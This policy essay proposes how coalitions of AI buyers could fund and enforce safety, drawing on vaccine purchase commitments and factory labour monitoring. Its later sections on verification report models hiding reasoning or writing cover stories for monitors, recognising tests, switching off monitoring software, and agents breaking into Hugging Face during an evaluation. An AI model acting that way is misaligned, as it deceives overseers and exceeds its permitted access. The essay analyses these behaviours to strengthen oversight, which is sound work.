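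One possibility is to pay developers for reaching an audited level of security around their model weights, the files a thief would need to run a stolen model. Auditors would inspect the defences, and hired attackers would then try to break in. The Institute for Progress (2025), an American think tank, proposed tying federal help for the most advanced AI data centres to existing security standards, such as the US government's rules for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. But it has also asked government agencies to agree on guidelines specifically for protecting weights and to test them in a government facility, which suggests that the existing standards are not enough.

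A developer could meet this specification at the audit and fall below it a year later because attackers have improved or managers have cut the security budget. The fund could therefore pay in yearly instalments, each after a new test. It could not copy the vaccine pilot's rule of paying in proportion to capacity, which suits vaccines because half the doses can protect half the children. A developer that secures half the computers holding its weights has achieved very little, because a thief needs only one copy.

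The fund could instead buy a verification tool, which would let outsiders check how a developer trains or uses its models without learning the developer's secrets. An example is a device attached to AI chips that can detect an undeclared training run. To test it, the organisers could run 1,000 computing jobs, 100 of which secretly broke the declared rules. They would pay if the device caught at least 95 of the 100 and raised no more than nine false alarms among the other 900.

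Like a vaccine, such a tool is a separate product that several companies could compete to make. However, the organisers can test it only against forms of cheating they have thought of, and a developer with billions of dollars at stake would look for others. The tool might also pass the test and never be used, since developers would have to agree to install it. Kremer and colleagues describe having the countries that receive a vaccine pay part of its price, as a safeguard against products that meet a specification but that nobody wants. A coalition could get a similar safeguard by withholding part of its payment until the tool was running in working data centres.

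Buyers would probably most like to pay for a model with a demonstrated safety property, but this is the hardest product to specify. Suppose the property is that a model does not switch off the software that monitors it, and the test consists of 3,000 tasks in which it could do so. If the model passes every time, the buyers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 such tasks. If customers gave it a million similar tasks a day, it could still fail nearly 1,000 times daily. This estimate holds only if the test resembles real use and the model behaves the same way when it is being tested. A developer can train its model to pass the tasks if the buyers publish them, but has to invest without knowing what the buyers will accept if they keep the tasks secret.

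### Proposals and early examples

No published plan for an AMC devoted to AI safety seems to exist. The closest proposal is the Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, which recommends prize competitions for verification technology, shared hardware for testing it and a data centre whose activity outsiders can fully verify. A prize usually pays once for a successful demonstration. An AMC could pay for every device that developers put to use, which would give the winner a reason to manufacture it in quantity.

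*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests rewards of millions or even billions of dollars for major safety breakthroughs, for example in understanding how models work internally. The organisers would have to define a breakthrough before anyone could rely on the money. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes using automated AMCs to direct AI systems towards neglected scientific problems, but not safety specifically.

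The UK government already uses advance market commitments to buy AI hardware. In June 2026 it announced a £150 million commitment to buy novel chips from start-ups and British firms, according to *A decisive shift to power British AI*. *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* reported that an earlier version of the scheme covered chips that met set performance standards for running AI models, and that ministers modelled it on the purchase of Covid vaccines. A chip's speed and energy use are easy to measure, so specifying them avoids most of the problems of specifying a safety property.

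The vaccine pilot increased the supply of a nearly finished product, but Gavi's evaluators found no sign that it sped up research. That is discouraging for verification tools, because much of the hardware for verifying AI has yet to be built. Research grants would probably have to come first. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls public grants essential for AI safety research because the research has high initial costs and shared benefits. It adds that if governments required AI companies to insure themselves through a jointly owned insurer, the companies would in effect fund such research together.

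A fund would have more influence over specialist suppliers than over frontier developers. The vaccine pilot's $1.5 billion would transform a start-up that makes monitoring devices, but Anthropic earned that much in about eight days in the third quarter of 2026. The members would also want something in return. Frontier's buyers can count the carbon removal they buy towards their own climate targets, and members of an AI fund might receive early use of a tool or access to its findings. An assurance contract would protect those who sign first.

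Kremer and colleagues warn that companies with a product close to market will lobby for a specification that suits their own approach and excludes their rivals. Anthropic and Google, both buyers in Frontier, would have a conflict of interest if they joined an AI fund, because they could also be its suppliers. Politicians also tend to prefer products that will arrive while they are in office, even though a more distant target may bring larger benefits. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several commitments together, some for products nearly ready and some for distant ones. A coalition could offer most of its money for security and verification tools, and reserve a smaller sum for a safety property that nobody can yet test reliably. It would pay out that sum only if someone devised a convincing test and a developer then passed it.

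## The Fair Labor Association and monitoring paid for by the buyers

Buyers of vaccines or carbon removal can test what they receive, but a clothing brand cannot tell from a shirt whether the factory paid its workers properly. Somebody has to visit the factory, and the Fair Labor Association arranges these visits for brands and universities. Companies provide most of its money and hold about a third of its board seats, so its history is good evidence of how monitoring works when the buyers pay for it.

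### How the association began

In 1996, after reports of abuses in factories that supplied American brands, President Clinton brought together companies including Nike and Liz Claiborne, two trade unions and several human rights groups to write a common code. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Freedom of Association Rights* (Anner, 2012) describes how the group split. The unions wanted a living wage, monitors independent of the companies, and pressure on governments, such as China's, that ban independent unions. The companies said the rest of the industry would never accept these terms, and they threatened to leave over the demand to put pressure on governments. In April 1997 they reached a deal with the more moderate groups, and the unions walked out. Those who stayed founded the Fair Labor Association in 1999. Any coalition that needs to grow can expect the same argument, because each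 strict condition deters prospective members.

The founders gave six board seats to companies and six to non-profit groups, and required two-thirds of each side to approve any change to the code. The board now has 19 members, according to the Fair Labor Association (2023): six each from companies, universities and civil society, plus an independent chair. Anner found no trade union on the board in 2012. A representative of the Turkish union Öz İplik-İş joined the board in July 2025 (Fair Labor Association, *FLA welcomes new company members at July 2025 board meeting*, 2025).

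Companies provide a larger share of the association's money than of its board seats. The association's income in 2010 was $4.35 million. Anner estimates that companies paid about two-thirds of the $3.7 million in membership dues, plus roughly $360,000 in fees for monitoring and workshops. Together, these payments made up about 65% of the association's income. Apple joined soon afterwards and paid $250,000 in dues, equal to nearly 6% of the 2010 income.

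### What members promise and how the association checks

The code covers wages, working hours, health and safety, child and forced labour, harassment and discrimination. It also covers freedom of association, which means workers' right to form unions, bargain collectively and strike. Where the code and local law differ, the stricter rule applies.

The association accredits brands rather than certifying factories. Accreditation takes several years, during which the association evaluates a brand's systems for protecting workers. One reason for this choice may be the number of factories. In 2008 members bought from 4,532 factories, and the association had about 120 audited each year. At that rate, auditors would need about 38 years to visit every factory once. A brand, by contrast, deals with its suppliers every season and can threaten to take its orders elsewhere. Auret van Heerden, then the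 association's head, called the use of that power "a stroke of absolute genius".

The Fair Labor Association checks on brands by paying auditing firms to inspect a random sample of the brands' suppliers. Its board approves the assessors, who numbered 96 in 22 countries in January 2026, according to the association's *Assessments*. In the years Anner studied, the published reports left out each factory's name and exact location, so outsiders could not check what the auditors had found.

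Anyone can also report a serious or persistent violation at a member's supplier, as the Fair Labor Association's *Fair Labor Investigations* explains. If the association accepts the complaint, the brand can investigate it or leave that to the association. *The value of complaints mechanisms in private labour regulation of GVCs* (Harrison, Parejo and Wielga, 2023) reports that the investigator is usually a consultant paid by the brand. When the investigator finds a violation, the association and the brand write a plan to correct it and are responsible for making the factory carry it out.

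### What the routine audits missed

Anner coded all 805 factory audits the association conducted from 2002 to 2010, which recorded about 14,400 violations. He compared them with the 19 complaints the association investigated in the same period and with its figures on how often factories corrected a problem.

| | Health and safety | Freedom of association |
|---|---|---|
| Share of violations found in routine audits | 40% | 5% |
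| Share of violations found through complaints | 13% | 32% |
| Fully or partly corrected, 2007–2010 | 79% | 38.5% |

Wages, benefits and working hours made up another 31% of the violations in routine audits. The complaints probably overstate the share of union problems, because unions and their allies file most of them. But other evidence suggests that the audits badly understated it. Anner scored each country by the number of union violations the auditors found per factory, then compared the scores with two independent indexes of labour rights. The indexes correlated at 0.63 with each other, but at only 0.16 and 0.31 with the audit scores. In nine years the auditors recorded no union violations in Guatemala, which both indexes placed among the worst countries.

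This is partly because an auditor can see a blocked fire exit but has to win workers' trust to learn that a manager threatened a union organiser. Anner argues that the brands' interests matter too. Safe factories protect a brand's reputation, while a strong union can raise its costs and interrupt its supplies. Brands can also leave a monitoring programme they find too strict for a more lenient one, so the programme's staff have a reason to be cautious even if no brand complains.

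The remedies support this argument. When auditors found violations of union rights, they most often told the factory to write a policy (47% of proposals) or complete training (27%). Anner found no case between 2002 and 2009 of a factory being penalised for such a violation. But brands do cut off suppliers that use child labour, and factories fully or partly corrected 85.5% of child labour violations. Suppliers seem to weigh costs similarly. *Between legitimacy and cost* (2024) found that suppliers violated workers' right to form a union less often than the more expensive rights to run one and bargain through it.

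### Russell Athletic in Honduras

The association has also rejected an expert's finding of a union violation. In July 2008, workers at a Russell Athletic factory in Honduras began bargaining through their union. The talks stalled, and in October the company announced that it would close the factory, citing economic reasons. The union said the company's real purpose was to get rid of the union.

Russell was a member of the association, which hired consultants to examine documents at the parent company's headquarters in Kentucky. The consultants found no written evidence of an anti-union motive. Auditors from the firm ALGI then visited Honduras. They interviewed many of the workers in groups inside the factory, at times with a manager outside the door. They reported no evidence "beyond a shadow of doubt" of hostility to the union.

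Labour groups objected, and the association brought in Adrian Goldin, a consultant to the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. Goldin concluded that the union was a significant reason for the closure. The association weighed the three reports and accepted the company's explanation. Yet its benchmarks, as Anner reprints them, put the burden of proof on the employer, which must supply evidence of its reasons if it is accused of closing a factory to defeat a union.

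About 110 universities then cancelled or did not renew contracts that let Russell put their names on clothing. The association reversed its ruling and placed Russell under review, and the company reopened the factory and recognised the union. Unlike the auditors, the universities could withdraw business that Russell needed. The gain may not have lasted, as Canning (2025), in *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers*, reports that Russell's parent company has since closed its last unionised garment factories in Honduras.

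### What people who complained received

The association received 68 complaints between 2013 and June 2022 and accepted 48 of them. Harrison and colleagues interviewed 34 people involved in 30 of these cases. The association found a violation and called for a remedy in 61% of decided cases. Complainants received some benefit, such as compensation or their old jobs back, in more than two-thirds of those, which is at least four in ten of all decided cases.

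The benefit was often partial. After a fire closed the CSA factory in Guatemala, its workers reportedly received less than 10% of what they were owed. After a complaint, payments from Gap and Hanesbrands raised the total to nearly 50%. About 85% of the complainants interviewed said they would use the system again, partly because they expected even less from their national courts.

Few workers have access to this system. Only three of the 48 complaints came from China and Vietnam, although these countries had more than half of the workers in members' supplier factories in 2010. Neither country has independent unions of the kind that file most complaints elsewhere. Complaints took an average of 8.4 months. Some workers faced threats or could not find another job because factories had blacklisted them. A Guatemalan group that had helped with many cases reported reprisals in all but one.

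A brand could also end a case, leaving the workers without a remedy, by stopping its purchases from the factory. Workers who were forming a union at the Bienno factory in Guatemala complained in January 2020. Hanesbrands confirmed their allegations and drew up a plan, but in December it stopped buying from the factory, and the association decided that it no longer had a basis for pursuing the plan. The association's most common reason for refusing to accept a complaint was that the factory no longer supplied any member.

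### The dispute over Hong Seng

Canning wrote her case studies for Partners for Dignity and Rights, which campaigns for binding agreements with brands. One is about Hong Seng Knitting, a Nike supplier in Thailand. When orders fell in 2020, managers asked workers to sign forms accepting unpaid leave. Canning says that Thai law entitled workers who didn't sign to at least 75% of their wages. After a worker named Kyaw San Oo objected on Facebook, the factory reported him to the police, and he fled to Myanmar with his wife and baby.

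The Worker Rights Consortium, a monitoring group that takes no money from brands, reported in 2021 that managers had coerced the workers. Nike disagreed, citing two investigations it had commissioned but not published. According to the Fair Labor Association (2024), a University of Michigan professor on the association's own board filed a complaint with it in March 2024. The association appointed a Thai law professor, who surveyed 537 workers and interviewed more than 100. She concluded that most had not felt coerced, but recommended paying them half of the lost wages because the unpaid leave broke the association's standards. Nike offered the full amount.

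Canning objects that the investigator held 100 of her 102 interviews with current workers at the factory, where they had reason to fear their managers. She also says the association changed its online summary after protests without acknowledging the change. In its *Hong Seng Final Summary* (2026), the Fair Labor Association points out that the consortium's investigators had interviewed only 11 of about 3,000 workers, had not seen the payroll and had won the workers no money. Workers were still waiting for payment when Canning wrote in June 2025. A year later the association closed the case after verifying that the factory had given current workers paid leave and was paying former workers in cash. Kyaw San Oo had received about $1,750, then a further sum in December 2025.

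Canning is right that more interviews do not help if all the workers have the same reason to keep quiet. But the association could get the payroll records and the money because Nike cooperated with it. It also sent staff to the factory in January 2026 to check the remedy. Even so, workers waited about five years for pay that in most cases covered nine days, and Nike agreed only after a long student campaign.

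### How much depends on who pays

Auditors tend to find fewer violations when the company they inspect pays them. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) cites a study of 16,795 audits in 66 countries in which auditors reported fewer violations if the supplier paid than if the buyer did. Similarly, investigators upheld 74% of complaints to the association when the brand ran the investigation, 69% when the association did and 29% when the factory did, although factories ran only seven investigations. Monitoring therefore seems to work better when brands pay for it than when factories do. These figures cannot show what investigators with no ties to either would have found.

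Poor audit methods can miss abuse regardless of who pays for the audit. ELEVATE, an auditing company, found inhumane treatment in 0.8% of its audits in India, but 28% of the Indian workers who answered its own survey reported sexual harassment. ELEVATE had the same commercial interests in both cases. Workers presumably reported things in the survey that they would not tell a stranger on a short visit to the factory.

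The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a field experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Heavily polluting plants had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one would typically have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%.

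The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool.
- They sent engineers, unannounced, to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy, with 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half of auditors and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

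Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The changes cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

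The researchers made the changes as a package, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the common pool alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part needs the others. Without repeat measurements, for example, a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor. The regulator's powers also mattered. About 10% of the plants had had their water or electricity cut off in the year before the experiment, so the plants had good reason to clean up once the readings became accurate.

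This comparison suggests that the source of the money is only part of the association's problem. The association already chooses the auditors for its routine audits and pays them from a shared budget, as the researchers did in Gujarat. But it depends on its members for income, while Gujarat's regulator does not depend on the plants and can shut them down. The association's strongest penalty is to expel a company, and companies are already free to leave.

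### Two other ways to organise monitoring

Labour experts, university administrators and students founded the Worker Rights Consortium in 2000. Wooley (2013) explains in *Pitt and the Worker Rights Consortium*, a paper urging the University of Pittsburgh to join, that the consortium accepts money from universities, charities and governments. Its investigators, who include local people, usually respond to complaints and stress the need to interview workers where they can speak freely. The consortium also publishes the names of the factories.

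Anner found that the consortium was six times as likely as the association to find violations of union rights in a factory. That exaggerates the difference in quality, since the consortium mostly goes where workers have already complained. It also inspected only 56 factories between 2002 and 2010, against the association's 805. The consortium has no brands as members, so it has to rely on universities to pressure them. This can work. After the owners of two Honduran factories fled in 2009, the consortium showed that Nike had made university clothing there, and Nike paid the workers' severance itself. When an Indonesian supplier closed in 2011, Nike alerted the consortium.

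The Bangladesh Accord, which brands signed after the Rana Plaza collapse, shows that monitoring paid for by brands can also be strict. Signatories paid according to how much they bought from Bangladesh, but unions held as many seats as brands on the steering committee, and the ILO provided a neutral chair. The brands could not overrule the chief safety inspector, who published reports on named factories. Brands had to make sure that their suppliers could afford the repairs, and to stop buying from any that refused to make them. Unions could enforce these promises through arbitration.

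Engineers working for the Accord inspected more than 1,600 factories, whereas the association's auditors visited about 3% of its members' suppliers each year. By the Accord's own count, factories had corrected nearly 90% of the hazards found in the first inspections by the end of 2018, though many missed their deadlines. That is not far above the association's correction rate of 79% for health and safety problems, which includes partial corrections. The Accord's greatest advantage may therefore have been that it covered every factory its members used. Its success with fire doors and weak columns is poor evidence that it could have protected unions, because violations of union rights are much harder for inspectors to detect.

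### Findings that members can afford to accept

A coalition of AI buyers would have only a few developers to monitor, so it could examine all of them thoroughly. If its members spent $2 billion a year on AI, as in the earlier example with a 4% threshold, and paid 0.5% of that into a common fund, the fund would receive $10 million a year, more than twice the association's income in 2010. Members could commit the money several years ahead, so none could withdraw it after an unwelcome report. The coalition could also assign auditors to AI companies at random and have a separate team repeat some of the auditors' tests without warning. Developers' employees, like garment workers, will know about problems that visiting auditors miss, and they would need a way to report them without their managers finding out.

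Even then, members would have a reason to prefer that monitors find no violations. A brand with hundreds of suppliers can drop one factory fairly easily, as Hanesbrands did in Guatemala, but it is harder for a company to leave one of the three leading developers after building its software around that developer's models. If a violation obliged every member to leave, those with influence over the monitors would be tempted to narrow the investigation or ask for more proof. They would not need to falsify anything, since a very high standard of proof was enough in the Russell case.

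A smaller penalty could make members more willing to accept bad findings. The pledge could require each member to move 10% of its spending to another developer until the violation is corrected. An average member with a budget of $7 million would have to move $700,000, which is manageable for a firm that already uses several suppliers. The developer may well take this more seriously than a threat to withdraw everything, because it can believe that members will carry it out. The percentage could rise every few months if the developer delays. The pledge should fix these steps in advance and leave the monitors to decide whether a violation has occurred, so that members cannot avoid moving their spending by disputing the facts.

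## What buyers can verify about an AI developer's safety practices

Monitors can tell whether a developer has broken a safety condition only if the condition describes something they can check. They can read what the developer publishes, ask an auditor whether the developer follows its own procedures, or test a model. Nobody can yet check whether a model's goals are safe. Customers also have no access to the models that developers use only internally, which may be more dangerous than the ones on sale.

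### Published documents

Buyers can most easily check conditions that require a developer to publish something, such as a safety framework, a system card or an incident report. A safety framework lists the dangers the developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them, and a system card gives the test results for one model. Anyone can see whether these documents exist, but checking their accuracy requires access to the developer's internal records.

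California already requires some safety disclosures by law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of such models with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but buyers do not see these. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company like Anthropic that earned this much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

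Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them for large-scale risks, secure them and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, so developers risk much larger penalties under the EU's rules than under California's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed a voluntary code of practice, under which they give the AI Office their safety frameworks and a detailed report on each model. They have to publish only summaries, and only if this would help to assess or reduce the risks, so most of the evidence goes to regulators rather than buyers. A coalition could ask developers to show its monitors the same reports in confidence, which would take little extra work because the reports already exist.

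A developer can satisfy a duty to publish a safety framework by writing a vague one. If the framework promises "appropriate safeguards" for dangerous models, hardly anything the developer does will break the promise. The developer can also rewrite the framework shortly before a release that would have broken the old one. Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the published policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Mengesha recommends that they exchange plans in advance, including how they would decide what to do after a warning sign.

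### Attested processes

Buyers have to rely on an auditor to verify some conditions, because doing so requires examining the developer's records and interviewing its staff. Many business customers already ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines controls over security and similar matters. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. Certification means that auditors found a working system for identifying and handling risks, but the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

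A newer certificate, AIUC-1, involves technical tests of AI agents, with new tests every quarter. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, accountants have begun to offer it together with SOC 2. Desai runs an audit firm that sells this kind of work, but also warns customers not to mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. For example, a developer could have auditors certify the service through which it sells a model, but not the computers on which it trains the next one. The certificate would be genuine but would not cover training.

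*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance to make such differences visible. They range from short audits of particular systems to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. No developer has reached the highest level, and some of the technology it requires does not exist yet.

Auditors can also check whether staff have a safe way to report problems. California requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. An auditor can confirm that the channel exists and that employment contracts do not forbid employees from using it. But a developer can meet the requirement and still receive no reports if employees think their managers will work out who complained.

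### The auditors due by 31 December 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to go further than these certificates. On 29 September 2026 their leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release.
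- An internal team checks that the controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives all the findings and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies set dates for these steps at a meeting with officials on 3 December. Each has until 31 December to hire its auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for the controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for the controls are due a month later, so the companies will hire their auditors before they have to settle the standards the auditors are supposed to apply. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish. They also promised only to "aim" for a board committee meeting by 31 January, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's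 AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The accord is voluntary, and Desai mainly criticizes it for not defining who counts as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could meet the deadline with a two-week review of one of its controls, done by a firm that helped design them. Buyers could supply the missing definitions in their contracts. Asking a company for a proper audit should be easier when it has already promised the President some kind of audit.

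### Tested properties

Outside testers can measure what a model does, such as whether it can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and can try to get past its safeguards. Their results depend on which version they receive. If a model with safeguards refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, testers cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. The difference matters because someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away. A serious test of dangerous capabilities therefore needs a version without safeguards, which developers do not sell.

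These tests are better at finding dangers than at ruling them out. Getting a model to break into a test network shows that it can, but a team that fails may have given up too early or used poor prompts. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which weakens test results as evidence. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that frontier systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

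A developer that wanted only to pass safety tests could train the model on published test questions, give the testers only a few days, or have them test an early version and then change it. Buyers can prohibit each of these tricks in a contract if they anticipate them.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute both test models before release. The newsletter Superintelligence reported that the American centre had made new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and that Microsoft had also signed a broader agreement with the British institute. Developers take part voluntarily and negotiate what the institutes see. Anthropic, for example, has given both institutes versions of its models with some or all safeguards removed. Buyers usually learn about the results from a few paragraphs in the developer's own system card.

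### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that such tests miss harm a model may cause inside the company long before it goes on sale. They also miss the company's own practices, such as whether its monitoring software covers every use of the model, and much of the risk depends on these. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, concludes that evaluators need to work inside the company with the same access as employees.

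Anthropic and OpenAI both began to let evaluators in during the autumn of 2026.

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Six staff with company equipment and access close to an employee's |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
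| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer | Six staff for four months |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | On site for six weeks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

METR, a non-profit, will publish its assessments of Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026), but it can require METR to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic has also appointed SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on it financially. Accenture is an awkward choice by that standard,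 because it has a large business helping companies adopt Claude.

OpenAI gives its evaluators less freedom. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which the company chose the four organisations and limited what each may examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for instance, describes a review limited to OpenAI's alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but argues it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the promise.

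The rules on publication matter most to buyers, who will see only what the evaluators publish. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If the records Apollo can see do not settle the matter and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. Even this right is valuable, because a buyer who reads that OpenAI has refused several such requests will at least know to ask why. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this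 right an essential part of the agreement.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to the whole approach. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that METR is understaffed and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for the state and a bank cannot remove them.

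Gyges is right that METR cannot make Anthropic do anything, but METR can publish what it finds inside the company. A buyer coalition would lack that inside access, but it could respond to the findings by moving business elsewhere.

### Claims that nobody can settle

Buyers would most like to know whether a model's goals are safe. Tests cannot establish this, because a model that shares its developer's aims would give the same answers as one that cooperates only because it is useful for now. Researchers can read a model's written reasoning, but this may not match its actual reasoning. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports insiders' claims that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring them.

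A contract that required "aligned" models would therefore be as useless as a promise to pay for "safe AI".

Apollo's work at OpenAI is meant to break the question into parts that people can investigate. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke them into doing so, whether they have tried it during internal use, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind such an attempt. How much buyers can learn from the other findings depends largely on the last one. Suppose buyers think there is a 20% chance that a model has tried to undermine its developer, and the monitors find nothing. If the monitors would have caught 90% of such models, the chance falls to about 2%. If they would have caught only 10%, it falls to about 18%, and the buyers have learned almost nothing. Buyers should ask how well the monitoring works before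 they rely on a clean record. People can test the monitoring by imitating a misbehaving model and counting how often the monitors notice.

### The product and the company

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than those they sell. According to Mills, many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely, internal tests found them difficult or impossible to contain, and some insiders want the companies to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous and Mills gives no test results, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the problem is. There is public evidence that stronger internal models exist, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

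Unreleased models have also caused harm outside the companies developing them. In July 2026, during an evaluation, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo points out that no test of a finished product could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Suppose a coalition requires outside testing of every model its members buy. A developer finishes a powerful model in January, uses it internally to write code and run experiments, and never sells it. In September it releases a weaker model, which passes the test. The developer has met the condition, even though nobody outside the company has examined the January model, which is the one its own staff worry about.

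The condition might even make matters worse, because it adds to the cost of releasing a model but not of using one internally. Employees at both companies are already debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company said it had delayed training one recent model to improve security, and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Customers can't check either statement, because their contracts give them the use of a model and perhaps a security report, but no right to see what happens in the developer's research department.

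A coalition that cares about these risks therefore needs conditions on the company, and an evaluator with enough access to check them.

### Four conditions for a contract

The following drafts assume that the coalition chooses an independent evaluator and pays it from a common fund. A developer cannot meet any of the four for coalition members alone. The drafts leave out the security of model weights, which is so expensive to improve that buyers may do better to pay for it through an advance market commitment.

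> The Developer shall give the Evaluator the same access that its own risk-assessment staff have to every model it trains or uses, whether or not it plans to release the model, and shall give twelve months' notice before ending this access.

Anthropic already gives METR something close to this access, so the notice period would be its main concession. OpenAI would have to give far more access than it has so far. The most serious objection is Gyges's point that a developer can still shut the evaluator out at any time, and the contract can only discourage this. If the developer broke the condition, members could cancel their minimum-spend agreements without penalty, and investors would learn that it had something it did not want examined. The objection about friendships is easier to answer, because the coalition could exclude anyone with close personal ties to the developer's staff and replace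 the team every two years.

> The Developer shall report to the Evaluator within three days, and to the public within thirty, any event in which one of its models enters a computer system without permission or evades the software that monitors it.

Companies can evidently recognise when their models enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four such cases involving Claude models. However, a developer can report only the incidents it notices, so one with poor monitoring may appear to have a better record than one that monitors well. Members should therefore penalise a developer for hiding incidents, but never for the number it reports.

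The evaluator could look for hidden incidents by reading a random sample of the developer's records. Suppose the monitoring software flagged 20,000 events in a year, and the developer failed to report 200 that it should have. If the evaluator reads 300 of the flagged events, chosen at random, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 200. Sampling will not find events that the software never flagged, so the evaluator also has to test the software.

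> The Developer shall let any employee or contractor report a safety concern to the Evaluator in confidence, and shall not prevent the Evaluator from publishing its conclusions if they name no employee and reveal no trade secret.

This would remove OpenAI's power to decide whether an evaluator may use what employees say. A developer could fairly object that an employee with a grudge, or with only part of the facts, might seriously harm it, so the evaluator should give the developer two weeks to answer and print the answer next to the allegation. Employees might also not use the channel, since those who own shares lose money if a report scares off customers. But many of the people who spoke to Mills took a similar risk by talking to a journalist, and an evaluator can investigate a complaint far more thoroughly than a journalist can.

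> Before the Developer uses a new model for its own research or engineering, it shall give the Evaluator a written list of the findings that would make the Developer withdraw the model. The Evaluator may publish the list and publicly report whether the Developer kept to it.

Mengesha's idea of agreeing on a response in advance can also apply to models that customers never see. For example, a developer could agree to withdraw such a model if it disabled its monitoring software twice in a month. An evaluator could then check the records to confirm whether this had happened and whether the developer had withdrawn the model.

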